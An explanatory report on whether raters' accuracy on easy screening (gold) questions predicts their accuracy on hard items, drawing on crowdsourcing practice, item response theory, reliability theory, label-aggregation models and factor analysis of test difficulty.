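# Does Rater Accuracy on Easy Items Predict Accuracy on Hard Ones?

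## What is a screening test on easy items supposed to tell us?

Raters are people who label items or judge outputs so that others can use the results. They mark whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, whether a web page answers a search query, or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Much of this work is done through crowdsourcing, in which online platforms split a large job into small tasks and pay many strangers a few cents for each. Some of the judgments become training data for AI models, and the raters who supply them are called labelers.

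The requester, who pays for the work, cannot check every judgment without redoing the job. Requesters therefore use gold questions. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, defines these as questions whose answers the requester knows and has formalized in advance, so that a computer can check the responses. A set of gold questions used to decide who may work is a screening test.

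The requester hopes that raters who score well on the test will also be accurate on the rest of their work. This is least certain when the work is harder than the test. In this report, an easy item is one that most of the raters in question get right, and a hard item is one that few of them get right except by luck. Difficulty depends on the group, so a chest X-ray that is easy for radiologists may be hard for medical students.

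### How a platform uses gold questions

Appen supplies crowd workers for data labeling. According to its *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, applicants first take a quiz made up entirely of test questions. Anyone who fails gets no pay and can never work on that job. Workers who pass continue to get test questions mixed in with the real ones, normally one per page. Appen's *Quality Management* explains that if a worker's accuracy on these questions falls below the requester's threshold, the company removes the worker, discards that person's judgments and gives the work to someone above the threshold. Accuracy here means agreement with the job owner's answers, so a correct answer counts against a worker when the owner's answer is wrong.

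A requester needs many gold questions. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 per job, since each worker may see a given question only once. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes how questions repeat when the pool is small, and workers flag them. It also reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions each worker gets should be the square root of the number of labels they provide, so someone who labels 400 items should get 20.

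### Why gold questions tend to be easy

To write a gold question, somebody must know the answer for certain, have found it without much effort, and be able to put it in a form a computer can score. Each of these conditions makes gold questions more likely to be easy.

Certainty matters for a statistical reason, which is clearest in the case of preference labels, where a rater picks the better of two chatbot replies. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, offer a simple model of such a rater. With probability θ the rater pays attention to an item, and otherwise guesses. Let *p* be the chance that an attentive rater prefers the first reply. The chance that this rater picks the first reply is then

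θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2.

If *p* is one half, the expression equals one half for any θ, and the requester learns nothing about the rater from the answer. If *p* is 0.98, a fully attentive rater picks the first reply 98% of the time and a guesser picks it 50% of the time. The further *p* is from one half, the better the item separates attentive raters from guessers. Liu and colleagues therefore use a reward model (an AI model trained to predict human preferences) to estimate *p* for every pair, and they choose the pairs with *p* furthest from one half as gold, with human experts as an optional second filter. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where its predictions were most certain, so a machine can already answer most of the gold chosen this way.

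Other procedures have much the same effect. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent document, describes selecting gold units based on workers' responses and accuracy, and dropping units that prove too subjective. Appen wants test questions that are hard enough to test performance but "easy enough for those who are following the job instructions", and it automatically pauses a job if too many workers miss and contest them. This is a reasonable defence against bad answer keys, but a sound question that only one worker in five can answer would be hard to distinguish from a faulty one.

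Question sets written to test AI models give some idea of how much work hard gold takes and how often its answers may be wrong. *FrontierMath* consists of original mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 questions at the frontier of academic knowledge, and experts who reviewed its public set disagreed with about 15.4% of the answers. For biology and chemistry, the research organisation FutureHouse put the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29%, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. If a requester built a screening test from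 questions like these, and the 15.4% were all errors in the key, a flawless rater would score 84.6% on average and would fail a 20-question test with a pass mark of 85% more than one time in three.

The need for automatic scoring further limits which items can be used for screening. Research on gold has dealt mainly with multiple-choice questions, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* points out, and some of its methods do not carry over to other kinds of task. A rater can answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a long argument holds together, but that answer does not show whether the rater found the flaw.

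### An example: which sentence is harder to read?

In *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context*, Schumacher, Frishkoff and colleagues (2016) wanted to rank 120 English sentences by reading difficulty. They showed crowd workers two sentences at a time and asked which was more difficult. They showed each of 300 pairs in both orders and collected seven judgments per order, for a total of 4,200. A second group of workers judged the same sentences inside their original passages.

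For each version, the researchers made at least 40 gold pairs, choosing sentences distinct enough for workers to answer correctly with ease. Each page had three questions, one of them gold. To stay in the job, a worker had to keep 85% accuracy on the gold questions and spend at least 25 seconds on each page.

The real pairs were made differently. The researchers sorted sentences into six bands by the school grade level of the document each came from, and paired every sentence with one from each of the other bands. A sentence from a second-grade text might therefore be paired with one from a third-grade text. A document's level is also only a rough guide to the level of a single sentence, so some pairs could be very close. Most evidently were not, since agreement among workers averaged about 90%. But workers could still have split almost evenly on a minority of pairs, and we would like to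 know how well a score of 85% on the gold pairs predicts accuracy on those.

The study cannot settle this, because the real pairs had no answer key when the workers judged them. Instead, the researchers penalized workers who departed from the most frequent answer. Each penalty equaled the share of workers who had given that answer, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone whose penalties were too high. This is sensible for ordinary pairs, since it penalizes dissent less on a close call than on an obvious one. But when most workers get a pair wrong, the method penalizes those who are right, and the penalty grows as their share shrinks.

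Afterwards, a teacher with 30 years' experience in reading instruction assigned a grade level to every sentence, and the crowd's ranking correlated with the teacher's at 0.85. This is good evidence for the ranking as a whole, which is what Schumacher and colleagues wanted, but weak evidence about close pairs, because a ranking can correlate well by getting the widely separated sentences right. It also doesn't show whether the workers with the best gold scores judged close pairs best.

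### Attention, understanding and skill

Almost no one who guesses at random will pass gold of this kind at an 85% threshold, because a worker who flips a coin has roughly one chance in 800 of getting at least 17 out of 20 two-way questions right. What else a pass shows depends on how the requester wrote the questions.

Some questions test only whether the rater is paying attention. In *Why do you need checks in your study?*, Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, sets strict rules for these attention checks. A check may tell participants to select "Green", or ask whether they agree that they swim across the Atlantic to get to work. It must not assume prior knowledge. Prolific's example of a bad check is a question that requires knowing where the 1980 Olympics took place, because an attentive person might not know. These checks are therefore designed to carry no information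 about skill.

Prolific treats comprehension checks separately. They test whether participants have understood the instructions, and Prolific requires that participants be able to reread the instructions and get at least two tries. Schumacher and colleagues wrote some of their gold items for a similar purpose. In the version with passages, workers were supposed to judge the sentence and ignore the text around it, so the researchers paired an easy sentence in a difficult passage with a difficult sentence in an easy passage. Workers who judged the passage instead would pick the wrong sentence.

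A rater may be attentive and fully understand the job, yet lack the skill to see which of two closely matched sentences is harder. Much of the literature on data quality leaves this person out. *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, a comparison of recruitment platforms, lists the kinds of respondent who give poor data: the inattentive, the dishonest, those who misunderstand the directions and those whose answers change over time. It does not include people who try hard, follow the directions and are consistently wrong. That omission is reasonable for opinion surveys, but it is a serious gap when the job is to find the right answer.

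Liu and colleagues' model has the same limitation. Its θ stands for commitment and takes the same value on every item, so a rater who is careful on the gold is, by assumption, careful on the hard pairs. The model cannot represent a rater who is careful everywhere but competent only on the easy pairs. As a remedy, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises that a qualification test should sufficiently cover the different questions in the task, but covering the hard ones requires hard gold, which is expensive.

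### Reliability and predictive validity

A requester would need to know the screening test's reliability and predictive validity, two concepts from the theory of mental testing. Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that reflects stable differences between people rather than chance. Predictive validity is the correlation, across raters, between test scores and accuracy on the work that matters.

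Easy tests tend to have low reliability, because nearly everyone does well and luck accounts for much of the remaining spread. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found very little difference between workers on a real platform on easy tasks, and much more on harder ones. In a hypothetical group of raters, suppose true accuracy on easy items averages 95%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance due to stable differences is 0.03², or 0.0009. On a test of 20 questions, luck adds a variance of about 0.0023. Reliability is then 0.0009 divided by 0.0032, or about 0.28, so most of the difference between raters' scores is noise. With 100 questions, reliability rises to about 0.66. A score that is mostly noise cannot correlate strongly with anything. But high reliability does not guarantee validity, since a long test of attention could give the same scores every time without predicting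 who can judge a close pair.

### Order and level

Even high predictive validity settles less than one might think. Consider three invented raters who answer two-way questions, on which a guesser gets 50%.

| Rater | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 56% |
| Ben | 93% | 53% |
| Carla | 86% | 51% |

All three would pass a threshold of 85%. They also rank in the same order on both kinds of item, with Ana best and Carla worst, and the correlation between the two columns is about 0.98. Yet all three are near chance on the hard items. Taking a majority vote doesn't help either. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 55% of the time, slightly less often than Ana alone.

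The table separates two claims that are easy to confuse, one about order (who is more accurate than whom) and one about level (how accurate they are). A correlation is evidence about order but not level, because adding 30 points to every figure in the last column, or subtracting 30, would not change it. The claim about level can also hold when the claim about order fails. For example, a group of specialists might all score about 90% on hard items while their ranking on the easy test is pure luck.

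Whether order or level matters depends on the decision. A requester with more applicants than places needs to know only the order, and would be right to hire Ana over Ben. Someone who will rely on the resulting labels needs to know the level, and Ana's labels on hard items are wrong 44% of the time. Establishing the order among weak performers also takes many questions. Ana and Ben would each have to answer about 2,200 hard questions with known answers for the three-point gap between them on hard items to reach twice its standard error.

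### Hard items that get an answer and hard items that never do

Researchers can directly measure whether accuracy on easy items predicts accuracy on hard ones only if someone eventually learns the answers to the hard ones. This happens for some hard items. A radiologist judges a shadow on a scan to be harmless, and a biopsy later shows whether the judgment was right. A forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and the event later happens or doesn't. A chess player chooses a move in a difficult endgame that a computer has solved. In such cases, researchers can score the hard judgments and compare the results with the same people's scores on easy items.

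For other hard items, the correct answer is never known. Perhaps nobody can establish which of two long AI-written research plans is sounder, or whether a summary of a thousand documents left out the one that mattered. Requesters face this problem fairly often. One researcher interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) named the lack of golden data as the main problem in their experiments and called quality control "almost near to impossible to achieve".

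All direct evidence on whether accuracy on easy items predicts accuracy on hard ones comes from items whose answers become known. Applying it to items whose answers never do is an inference, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, people who find out how their judgments turned out can learn from their mistakes, so a radiologist who sees biopsy reports may develop a skill on hard cases that a rater without such feedback never acquires. Second, the items that get answers are a selected group, since doctors order biopsies mainly for what already looks suspicious. More data of the same kind would not remove either concern. A correlation found among radiologists or forecasters applies to people judging unverifiable items only to the extent that the two kinds of work are alike, and anyone applying it has to argue for that similarity case by case.

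## What should we expect if one ability drives both easy and hard items?

The simplest reason accuracy on easy items might predict accuracy on hard ones is that both depend on a single ability. A rater with more of it would then do better on every item, including items nobody can check. Psychologists model this with item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's properties. In these models, accuracy on easy items does predict accuracy on hard ones, but easy items measure strong raters so imprecisely that a short test may show little sign of the relationship.

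### The Rasch model and its extensions

The simplest of the models bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It places people and items on one scale, and the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the item. *The “New Psychometrics”*, a textbook chapter on item response theory, compares test takers to high jumpers facing fences of different heights. Under the Rasch model, a jumper who is more likely than another to clear one height is also more likely to clear any other height.

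If the model is true, accuracy on easy items predicts how raters will rank on hard ones, but it isn't enough to predict how accurate each rater will be. For that, a requester also needs to know how difficult the hard items are. Test designers normally estimate difficulty from the share of people who answer correctly, which the requester can't compute without an answer key.

Real items differ in more than difficulty. Some separate strong people from weak ones sharply and others barely do, and on a multiple-choice item someone with no idea may guess right. Adding parameters for discrimination and guessing gives

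P = guessing + (1 − guessing) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty))).

Discrimination sets how steeply the probability rises with ability, and guessing sets the floor below which it cannot fall.

Once items differ in discrimination, one item can be harder than another for weak raters and easier for strong ones. For example, two items might both have difficulty 0 and no guessing, but discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A rater of ability −1 then has a 12% chance of getting the first item right and a 38% chance on the second, while a rater of ability 1 has chances of 88% and 62%. According to the chapter, some theorists reject everything beyond the Rasch model for this reason. It does not harm screening, though, because the stronger rater still has the better chance on both items. The stronger rater would lose this advantage only if some items had zero or negative discrimination, or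 depended on a different ability.

### Three raters and a pass mark

Suppose that Dan, Eva and Finn have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. They take a screening test of 20 gold questions, all of difficulty −2, and need 17 correct answers to pass. The work itself consists of items of difficulty 2, and for now nobody can guess the answers. The Rasch model gives these figures:

| Rater | Ability | Accuracy on easy items | Chance of passing | Accuracy on hard items |
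|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0 | 88% | 79% | 12% |
| Eva | 1 | 95% | 99% | 27% |
| Finn | 2 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Finn gets hard items right about four times as often as Dan and nearly twice as often as Eva, but the test rejects only about a fifth of raters like Dan and almost none like Eva.

A requester could rank raters by score instead of using a pass mark, but Finn outscores Eva on the 20 easy questions only about half the time. They tie 37% of the time, and Eva scores higher 13% of the time. If the 20 questions had a difficulty of 2, Finn would outscore her roughly nine times in ten. The requester could also require a perfect score on the easy test, which 8% of raters like Dan, 38% of raters like Eva and 70% of raters like Finn would achieve. This separates the three better but rejects three in ten of the best raters.

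Guessing narrows the differences further. If every question has two options and a rater who doesn't know the answer guesses right half the time, accuracy on hard items becomes 56% for Dan, 63% for Eva and 75% for Finn. On easy items it is 94%, 98% and 99%, and even Dan now passes the test 97% of the time. Finn still makes far fewer mistakes on hard items than Dan (25% against 44%), but nearly all raters at either level of ability pass.

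### Why easy items measure strong raters badly

Item information measures how much one answer helps to estimate a person's ability. In the Rasch model it equals P(1 − P), where P is the person's chance of answering correctly, and it peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5. For Eva, an item of difficulty 1 provides the full 0.25. She has about a 95% chance of getting an item of difficulty −2 right, so that item provides only about 0.045, a little under a fifth as much. Anyone more able than Eva would also nearly always get it right, so a correct answer does little to distinguish them from her.

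A test's information is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. For Eva, 20 items of difficulty −2 give a standard error of about 1.05, slightly more than the difference between her ability and Finn's. Twenty items of difficulty 1 give a standard error of 0.45. A requester would need about 110 easy items to get the same precision, which is more than Appen recommends for an entire job.

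A related problem is that ability estimates are unstable near the top of the scale. With 20 items of difficulty −2, a score of 18 corresponds to an estimated ability of 0.20 and a score of 19 to 0.94. A score of 20 has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps growing as the assumed ability rises. One misplaced click can therefore shift a strong rater's estimate too far for the other items to correct.

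Psychologists have the same problem with real tests. The textbook chapter analyzes the answers of 1,000 people to five questions from a law school admission test. Between 55% and 92% of them got each question right, and the test was most accurate at ordering the people with the lowest scores. In another example, one group took two reasoning tests. The hardest item on the easier test, Bond's Logical Operations Test, was below the ability of 22% of the group.

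Easy gold items are therefore useful for finding very weak or careless raters. For a rater of ability −2, an item of difficulty −2 is as informative as a Rasch item can be. But a requester should not use only very hard questions either. When raters can guess on a two-choice question, the most informative item is one they get right about 81% of the time, because near 50% it is hard to tell knowledge from luck. *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea in a labeling algorithm. Its model assumes that everyone answers the easiest tasks correctly and guesses on the hardest, so the algorithm estimates workers' ability mainly from tasks of medium difficulty.

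### How noise weakens the observed correlation

Low information means low reliability, and low reliability reduces predictive validity. Charles Spearman introduced the concept of reliability in 1904, according to a biographical account by the PMC Lab, and he also found how to correct a correlation for errors of measurement. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains why those errors matter. Chance errors in two sets of scores are unrelated to each other, so on average they add nothing to the covariance between the sets. They do increase the spread of each set, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads. It follows that

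observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.55, the observed correlation will be about 0.44. Testing more raters makes the estimate of 0.44 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.8. The observed correlation will get closer to 0.8 only if each rater answers more questions or better ones.

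The effect can be large even when the one-ability model is exactly right. Suppose equal numbers of raters like Dan, Eva and Finn each answer 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Their true accuracies on the two kinds of question correlate at 0.94 (below 1 only because the relationship is curved). Without guessing, the reliability is about 0.39 for the easy scores and 0.73 for the hard ones, so we should expect an observed correlation of about 0.50. With two-way questions, the reliabilities drop to 0.24 and 0.36, and the expected correlation drops to 0.27. A researcher who found 0.27 might wrongly conclude that easy and hard questions require different abilities.

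Researchers can reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, to estimate the true correlation. This full correction is appropriate for testing whether easy and hard items measure the same thing. To judge how useful the screening test would be, it is better to correct only for noise in the hard scores. That noise is a limitation of the study, whereas the requester has to choose people by their actual screening scores, noise included. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.55, this partial correction gives 0.59.

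### Labeling models with and without difficulty

Anyone who combines labels from several raters has to decide how much weight to give each rater's label on each item. Statisticians have proposed various models for this, which differ in what a rater's accuracy on easy items implies about their accuracy on hard ones.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when the true facts are unavailable. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from the labels, giving more weight to observers with low error rates, and re-estimating each observer's error rates by comparing their labels with those answers. The error rates may depend on the true answer but not on the item's difficulty. Under this model, a rater who is right 98% of the time on easy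 items is assumed to be right 98% of the time on hard ones, so raters keep the same accuracy and ranking on both.

In the two-way example, using raters' accuracy on easy items to judge their answers to hard ones can make us far too confident. Suppose Dan, Eva and Finn all give the same answer to a hard item, their errors are independent, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds that the shared answer is right are about 70,000 to 1 if we calculate them from the raters' accuracies on easy items, but 6.6 to 1, or a probability of 87%, if we use their accuracies on hard items.

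Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, addressed this with a model called GLAD, in which images differ in difficulty. The probability of a correct label is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness)),

where easiness is positive and difficulty is its reciprocal. As an image gets harder, every labeler's accuracy moves toward 50%. If two labelers have abilities of 1 and 2, their accuracies are about 95% and 99.8% on an image with an easiness of 3, and 55% and 60% on one with an easiness of 0.2. GLAD thus keeps the order of labelers and lets the level fall. It also implies that anyone who does better than chance on easy images does at least slightly better than chance on hard ones.

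One of the GLAD paper's simulations closely resembles the screening problem. Fifty simulated labelers judged 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. All the labelers were always right on easy images, but on hard ones good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but the results make sense only if the ratio was reversed. A majority vote would get about one image in ten wrong with two good labelers out of 50, but almost none wrong with 48.

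Good and bad labelers alike would have scored 100% on the easy images, so a test made of those images could not have told them apart. Only the hard images could, because two good labelers agree on them about 90% of the time and two bad ones about half the time. Whitehill and colleagues point out that a requester who knows some true labels can hold them fixed in the model, which may improve its other estimates. Doing this for images that everyone labels correctly would have added little here.

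Their evidence from real labelers is more modest. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether smiles in 160 photographs expressed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels, inferred from these judgments, matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while a majority vote matched on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Since a majority vote takes no account of ability or difficulty, this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from modeling difficulty.

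Other models subtract difficulty from ability, as Rasch did. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) describes one that works with any number of categories. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds discrimination and guessing, using the three-parameter formula above. It gives each rater two abilities, one for items whose true answer is yes (sensitivity) and one for items whose true answer is no (specificity). The guessing term keeps accuracy from falling below a floor, which the model estimates separately for each item. Without that term, accuracy would fall toward zero as difficulty rose, so raters would almost always choose the wrong one of two answers on the hardest items.

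In this model, raters keep the same order on easy and hard items only when those items have the same true answer. A rater may be best at recognizing decay in a dental X-ray and worst at recognizing its absence. If the gold questions are mostly positive cases and the hard items mostly negative ones, the screening test could rank raters wrongly even though difficulty itself doesn't change their order. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter also note that items with low discrimination are common in ordinary rating data. Such items preserve the order of raters but shrink the gaps between them, so choosing the top scorers helps less.

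The researchers tested 18 versions of the model on two datasets. In the first, five dentists each judged roughly 4,000 X-rays for early decay. The team simulated new ratings from each fitted model and checked whether the numbers of positive votes per dentist and per X-ray resembled the real ones. Only three versions passed both checks, and all three included difficulty. Dawid and Skene's model reproduced the totals per dentist but not per X-ray. In the second dataset, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one sentence implied another. No version reproduced the votes per item well, and Dawid and Skene's model did about as well as the versions with difficulty. The dental data are good evidence that X-rays differ in difficulty, but much weaker evidence that the same dentists are best on both easy and hard X-rays, because a model that was wrong about this could still match the vote totals.

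Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, model accuracy without a formula. They assume that workers can be ranked so that a better worker is at least as accurate as a worse one on every question, that all workers find the same questions harder, and that nobody's accuracy on any question is below 50%. Two workers can therefore be equally accurate on easy questions and differ widely on hard ones, or the reverse. If a worker is 98% accurate on an easy question, the model implies only that their accuracy on a harder one is between 50% and 98%.

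Even with such weak assumptions, the best achievable error is the same, up to a logarithmic factor, as under Dawid and Skene's much stricter ones. However, this result uses a measure of error that gives less weight to questions on which workers are close to guessing. For Dan, Eva and Finn, a mistake on a hard two-way item would count about one-eighth as much as a mistake on an easy one. This weighting is fair for comparing algorithms, since none can extract knowledge that the workers lack, but a low weighted error gives little assurance that the answers to hard items are correct.

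Shah and colleagues also consider organizations that test workers before hiring them and so know roughly how they rank. Their algorithm chooses the number of top workers whose answers lean clearly to one side on the most questions, then takes a majority vote among those workers. It doesn't need an estimate of anyone's accuracy. The guarantee for a given question requires that the workers together know enough and that the ranking is close enough to the true one. Swapping two workers in the ranking does more damage the more their accuracy on that question differs, and none if they are equally accurate. A ranking based on easy gold will often contain damaging swaps, such as placing Eva above Finn.

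## Do hard items call on the same ability as easy ones?

The Rasch model and its simpler extensions assume that accuracy on every item depends on one ability. In 1941 the psychologist J. P. Guilford published an analysis that seemed to contradict this. He used the Seashore test of pitch discrimination, in which listeners hear two tones and judge whether the second is higher or lower. The test's ten parts differed in the gap between the tones, from 30 cycles per second (easiest) to 0.5 (hardest).

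Guilford applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among a set of tests. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* (Bond, 1994) reports that Guilford found three factors. Loadings on the largest fell steadily as the parts got harder. The second factor was strongest for gaps of 2 to 5 cycles, and the third for gaps of 5 to 12. Guilford had no explanation for this pattern, but he accepted the hypothesis that the factors were distinct abilities. Under that hypothesis, the same kind of item could measure one ability in people who find it easy and another in people who find it hard.

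If hard items call on a different ability than easy ones, gold questions used to screen raters might measure the wrong ability when they are easier than the real work, even if they resemble it in every other way.

### How differences in difficulty create extra factors

Later that year, Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, showed that the more two items differ in difficulty, the lower the highest correlation they can have. Suppose 100 people answer two items, and one ability alone decides who passes, so that everyone who passes the hard item also passes the easy one. Ninety people pass the easy item and ten pass the hard one. Ten people therefore pass both, 80 pass only the easy item, and ten pass neither. The usual correlation for items scored pass or fail, called phi, is

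phi = (share passing both − *e* × *h*) / √(*e*(1 − *e*) × *h*(1 − *h*)),

where *e* and *h* are the pass rates on the easy and the hard item. Here it equals (0.10 − 0.09) / 0.09, or about 0.11. No other pattern of answers with these pass rates would give a higher figure. With pass rates of 90% and 80% the maximum is 0.67, and it reaches 1 only when the pass rates are equal.

If we add a second easy item that the same 90 people pass and a second hard item that the same ten people pass, the two easy items correlate at 1, and so do the two hard ones, but each easy item correlates with each hard item at only 0.11. A factor analysis of these correlations will find two factors, although there is only one ability.

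Ferguson concluded that an analysis will generally produce more factors when the items or tests have more degrees of difficulty. Bond finds this a more convincing explanation of Guilford's result than three separate hearing abilities within such a narrow range of tones. Bond is probably right, but Ferguson showed only that differences in difficulty could have produced extra factors, not that they produced all three of Guilford's. Unequal difficulty, like noise, can therefore make the correlation between raters' scores on easy and hard items low even when both depend on a single ability.

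### Two corrections and their limits

Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, argued that psychologists used the word "homogeneous" ambiguously, because a set of items can be homogeneous in content, in difficulty or in both. When items share content but differ in difficulty, the phi coefficient produces factors that reflect only the differences in difficulty. Wherry and Gaylord recommended using the tetrachoric correlation instead in every factor analysis. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* (1944) reports a similar spurious factor in tests of unequal difficulty and removes it by transforming the variances and covariances.

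The tetrachoric correlation assumes that a continuous, normally distributed ability lies behind each item and that people pass an item when their ability for it is above a cutoff. The pass rates determine the two cutoffs. The analyst then finds the correlation between the two abilities that best reproduces the numbers of people who passed both items, only one, or neither. In the example with 100 people, nobody failed the easy item and passed the hard one, so the estimate is 1, which is the correct value.

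This method's estimate can depend on very few people. Suppose 1,000 raters answer an easy item that 90% pass and a hard item that 10% pass. If the underlying abilities are unrelated, we should expect about ten raters to fail the easy item and pass the hard one. If the abilities correlate at 0.3, we should expect three, and at 0.5, fewer than one. A couple of misplaced clicks or lucky guesses could therefore change the estimate a great deal. Guessing also biases the estimate, because the method treats every correct answer as a sign of ability.

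*Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (McDonald, 1967) allows scores to be curved functions of a factor. Ordinary factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of factors, so a score has to rise in a straight line as a factor rises. But as ability increases, scores on an easy test rise early and level off near 100%, while scores on a hard test stay low and rise late. No single straight-line factor can fit both curves, so ordinary factor analysis adds a second factor to describe the bend. McDonald's procedure begins the same way, but the analyst then checks whether a curved function of fewer factors would fit the results. If the apparent second factor is only a curved function of the first, one ability is enough to explain the scores.

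McDonald warned that the practical difficulties grow ever faster as the number of factors increases, and he regarded the work as a foundation for later development. Even with better computers, a real second ability can look much like a curved relationship between scores and the first ability if nearly everyone who has the second also has a lot of the first.

### When easy and hard items really do measure different abilities

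In 1986 Mark Reckase and colleagues simulated a test whose easy items depended on one ability and whose hard items depended on another, unrelated one. They then fitted a model with a single ability. *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation* (Ackerman, 1987) reports that people in the lower tenths of the resulting scale differed mostly in the first ability, while people in the upper tenths differed mostly in the second. A requester who kept only the easy half of such a test could infer nothing about the ability that the hard half required, even from a perfect score.

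Ackerman repeated the exercise with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between the abilities, using 40 items and 1,000 simulated people. He made each item depend on both abilities to some degree, so the contrast between easy and hard items was weaker. He analyzed the data with two computer programs, and the meaning of the score clearly shifted in only one program's results, mainly when the correlation was low. At a correlation of 0.9, the data were almost the same as a single ability would have produced.

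In *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024) measured the shift more directly by simulating 10,000 people, with 20 items for each ability, and estimating how much each ability contributed to the overall score. When the abilities correlated at 0.7 and the two groups of items differed greatly in difficulty, the ability behind the easy items had a weight of about 0.62 in the lower half of the scale and 0.35 in the upper half. The weights for the other ability were almost exactly the reverse. The weights changed about as much when the abilities correlated at 0.8. At high correlations, though, the change matters less for ranking people, because those with more of one ability usually have more of the other.

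Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in a reading test that more than 75,000 American children took in kindergarten or first grade. The children named letters in the easiest items, and decoded words and filled in blanks in harder ones. The researchers found two abilities, one for letters and one for decoding, which correlated at about 0.62. The letter ability's weight in the overall score dropped from 0.44 in the lower half of the scale to 0.16 in the upper half, while the weight of decoding rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

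Educational researchers use the term "construct shift" for this kind of change between tests for different school grades. A mathematics test might mainly measure arithmetic in an early grade and algebra in a later one, so a child's progress between the tests would not be progress in a single ability. Li's *Exploring the Full-information Bifactor Model in Vertical Scaling with Construct Shift* proposes a model with one ability common to all grades and others specific to each grade. But *Validation of longitudinal achievement constructs* (2014), from the testing organization NWEA, cites a study by Wang and Jiao as evidence that tests can measure the same construct across grades.

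Difficulty and content can also change together within a single test. *Bias and Bias Correction Method for Nonproportional Abilities Requirement (NPAR) Tests* (Ip, Strachan and colleagues, 2019) describes tests whose difficult items depend more on secondary abilities, so a single score overestimates the primary ability. For example, a mathematics test that ends with long, wordy problems might overestimate the mathematical ability of pupils who read well. Ip and colleagues propose a correction and apply it to data from an international assessment. *A General Approach for Estimating Projective IRT Models* (Chalmers, Falk and Reise, 2026) presents a more general way to estimate related models, which restate the results of a multi-ability model in terms of fewer abilities. These methods need answers to items that involve the secondary abilities, so they can't help a requester who has only easy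 gold items.

Researchers disagree about how much the shift harms a single scale. According to Liao and colleagues, Strachan and colleagues think it distorts the scores, while Carlson thinks a single scale can still be reasonable if people's abilities lie close to a common path. Carlson's condition is plausible for young readers, because children usually learn letters before they learn to decode words. It is much less plausible for raters, because being more careful does not give a novice an oncologist's knowledge, and some oncologists are careless.

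### An example with care and knowledge

Suppose that raters' accuracy on easy items depends only on how careful they are, and that their accuracy on hard items depends only on how much they know about the subject. Accuracy on hard items averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A requester measures accuracy on easy items without any error and keeps the best tenth of applicants. If care and knowledge both follow normal distributions, the results depend on the correlation between them:

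| Correlation between care and knowledge | Chance that the more careful of two raters also knows more | Accuracy of the most careful tenth on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65.0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 68.2% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 71.3% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 74.5% |

If the requester could directly choose the most knowledgeable tenth of raters, those raters' accuracy would be 75.5%. So when care and knowledge have a correlation of 0.9, it hardly matters that the easy items measure the wrong ability. At 0.3, the screening test ranks two raters correctly only a little more often than chance, even though it measures care perfectly.

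Real screening tests are also noisy. With a reliability of 0.28, as calculated earlier for 20 easy questions, the requester would get only about half of each improvement in the last column. At a correlation of 0.6, the chosen raters would be right about 68% of the time instead of 71%.

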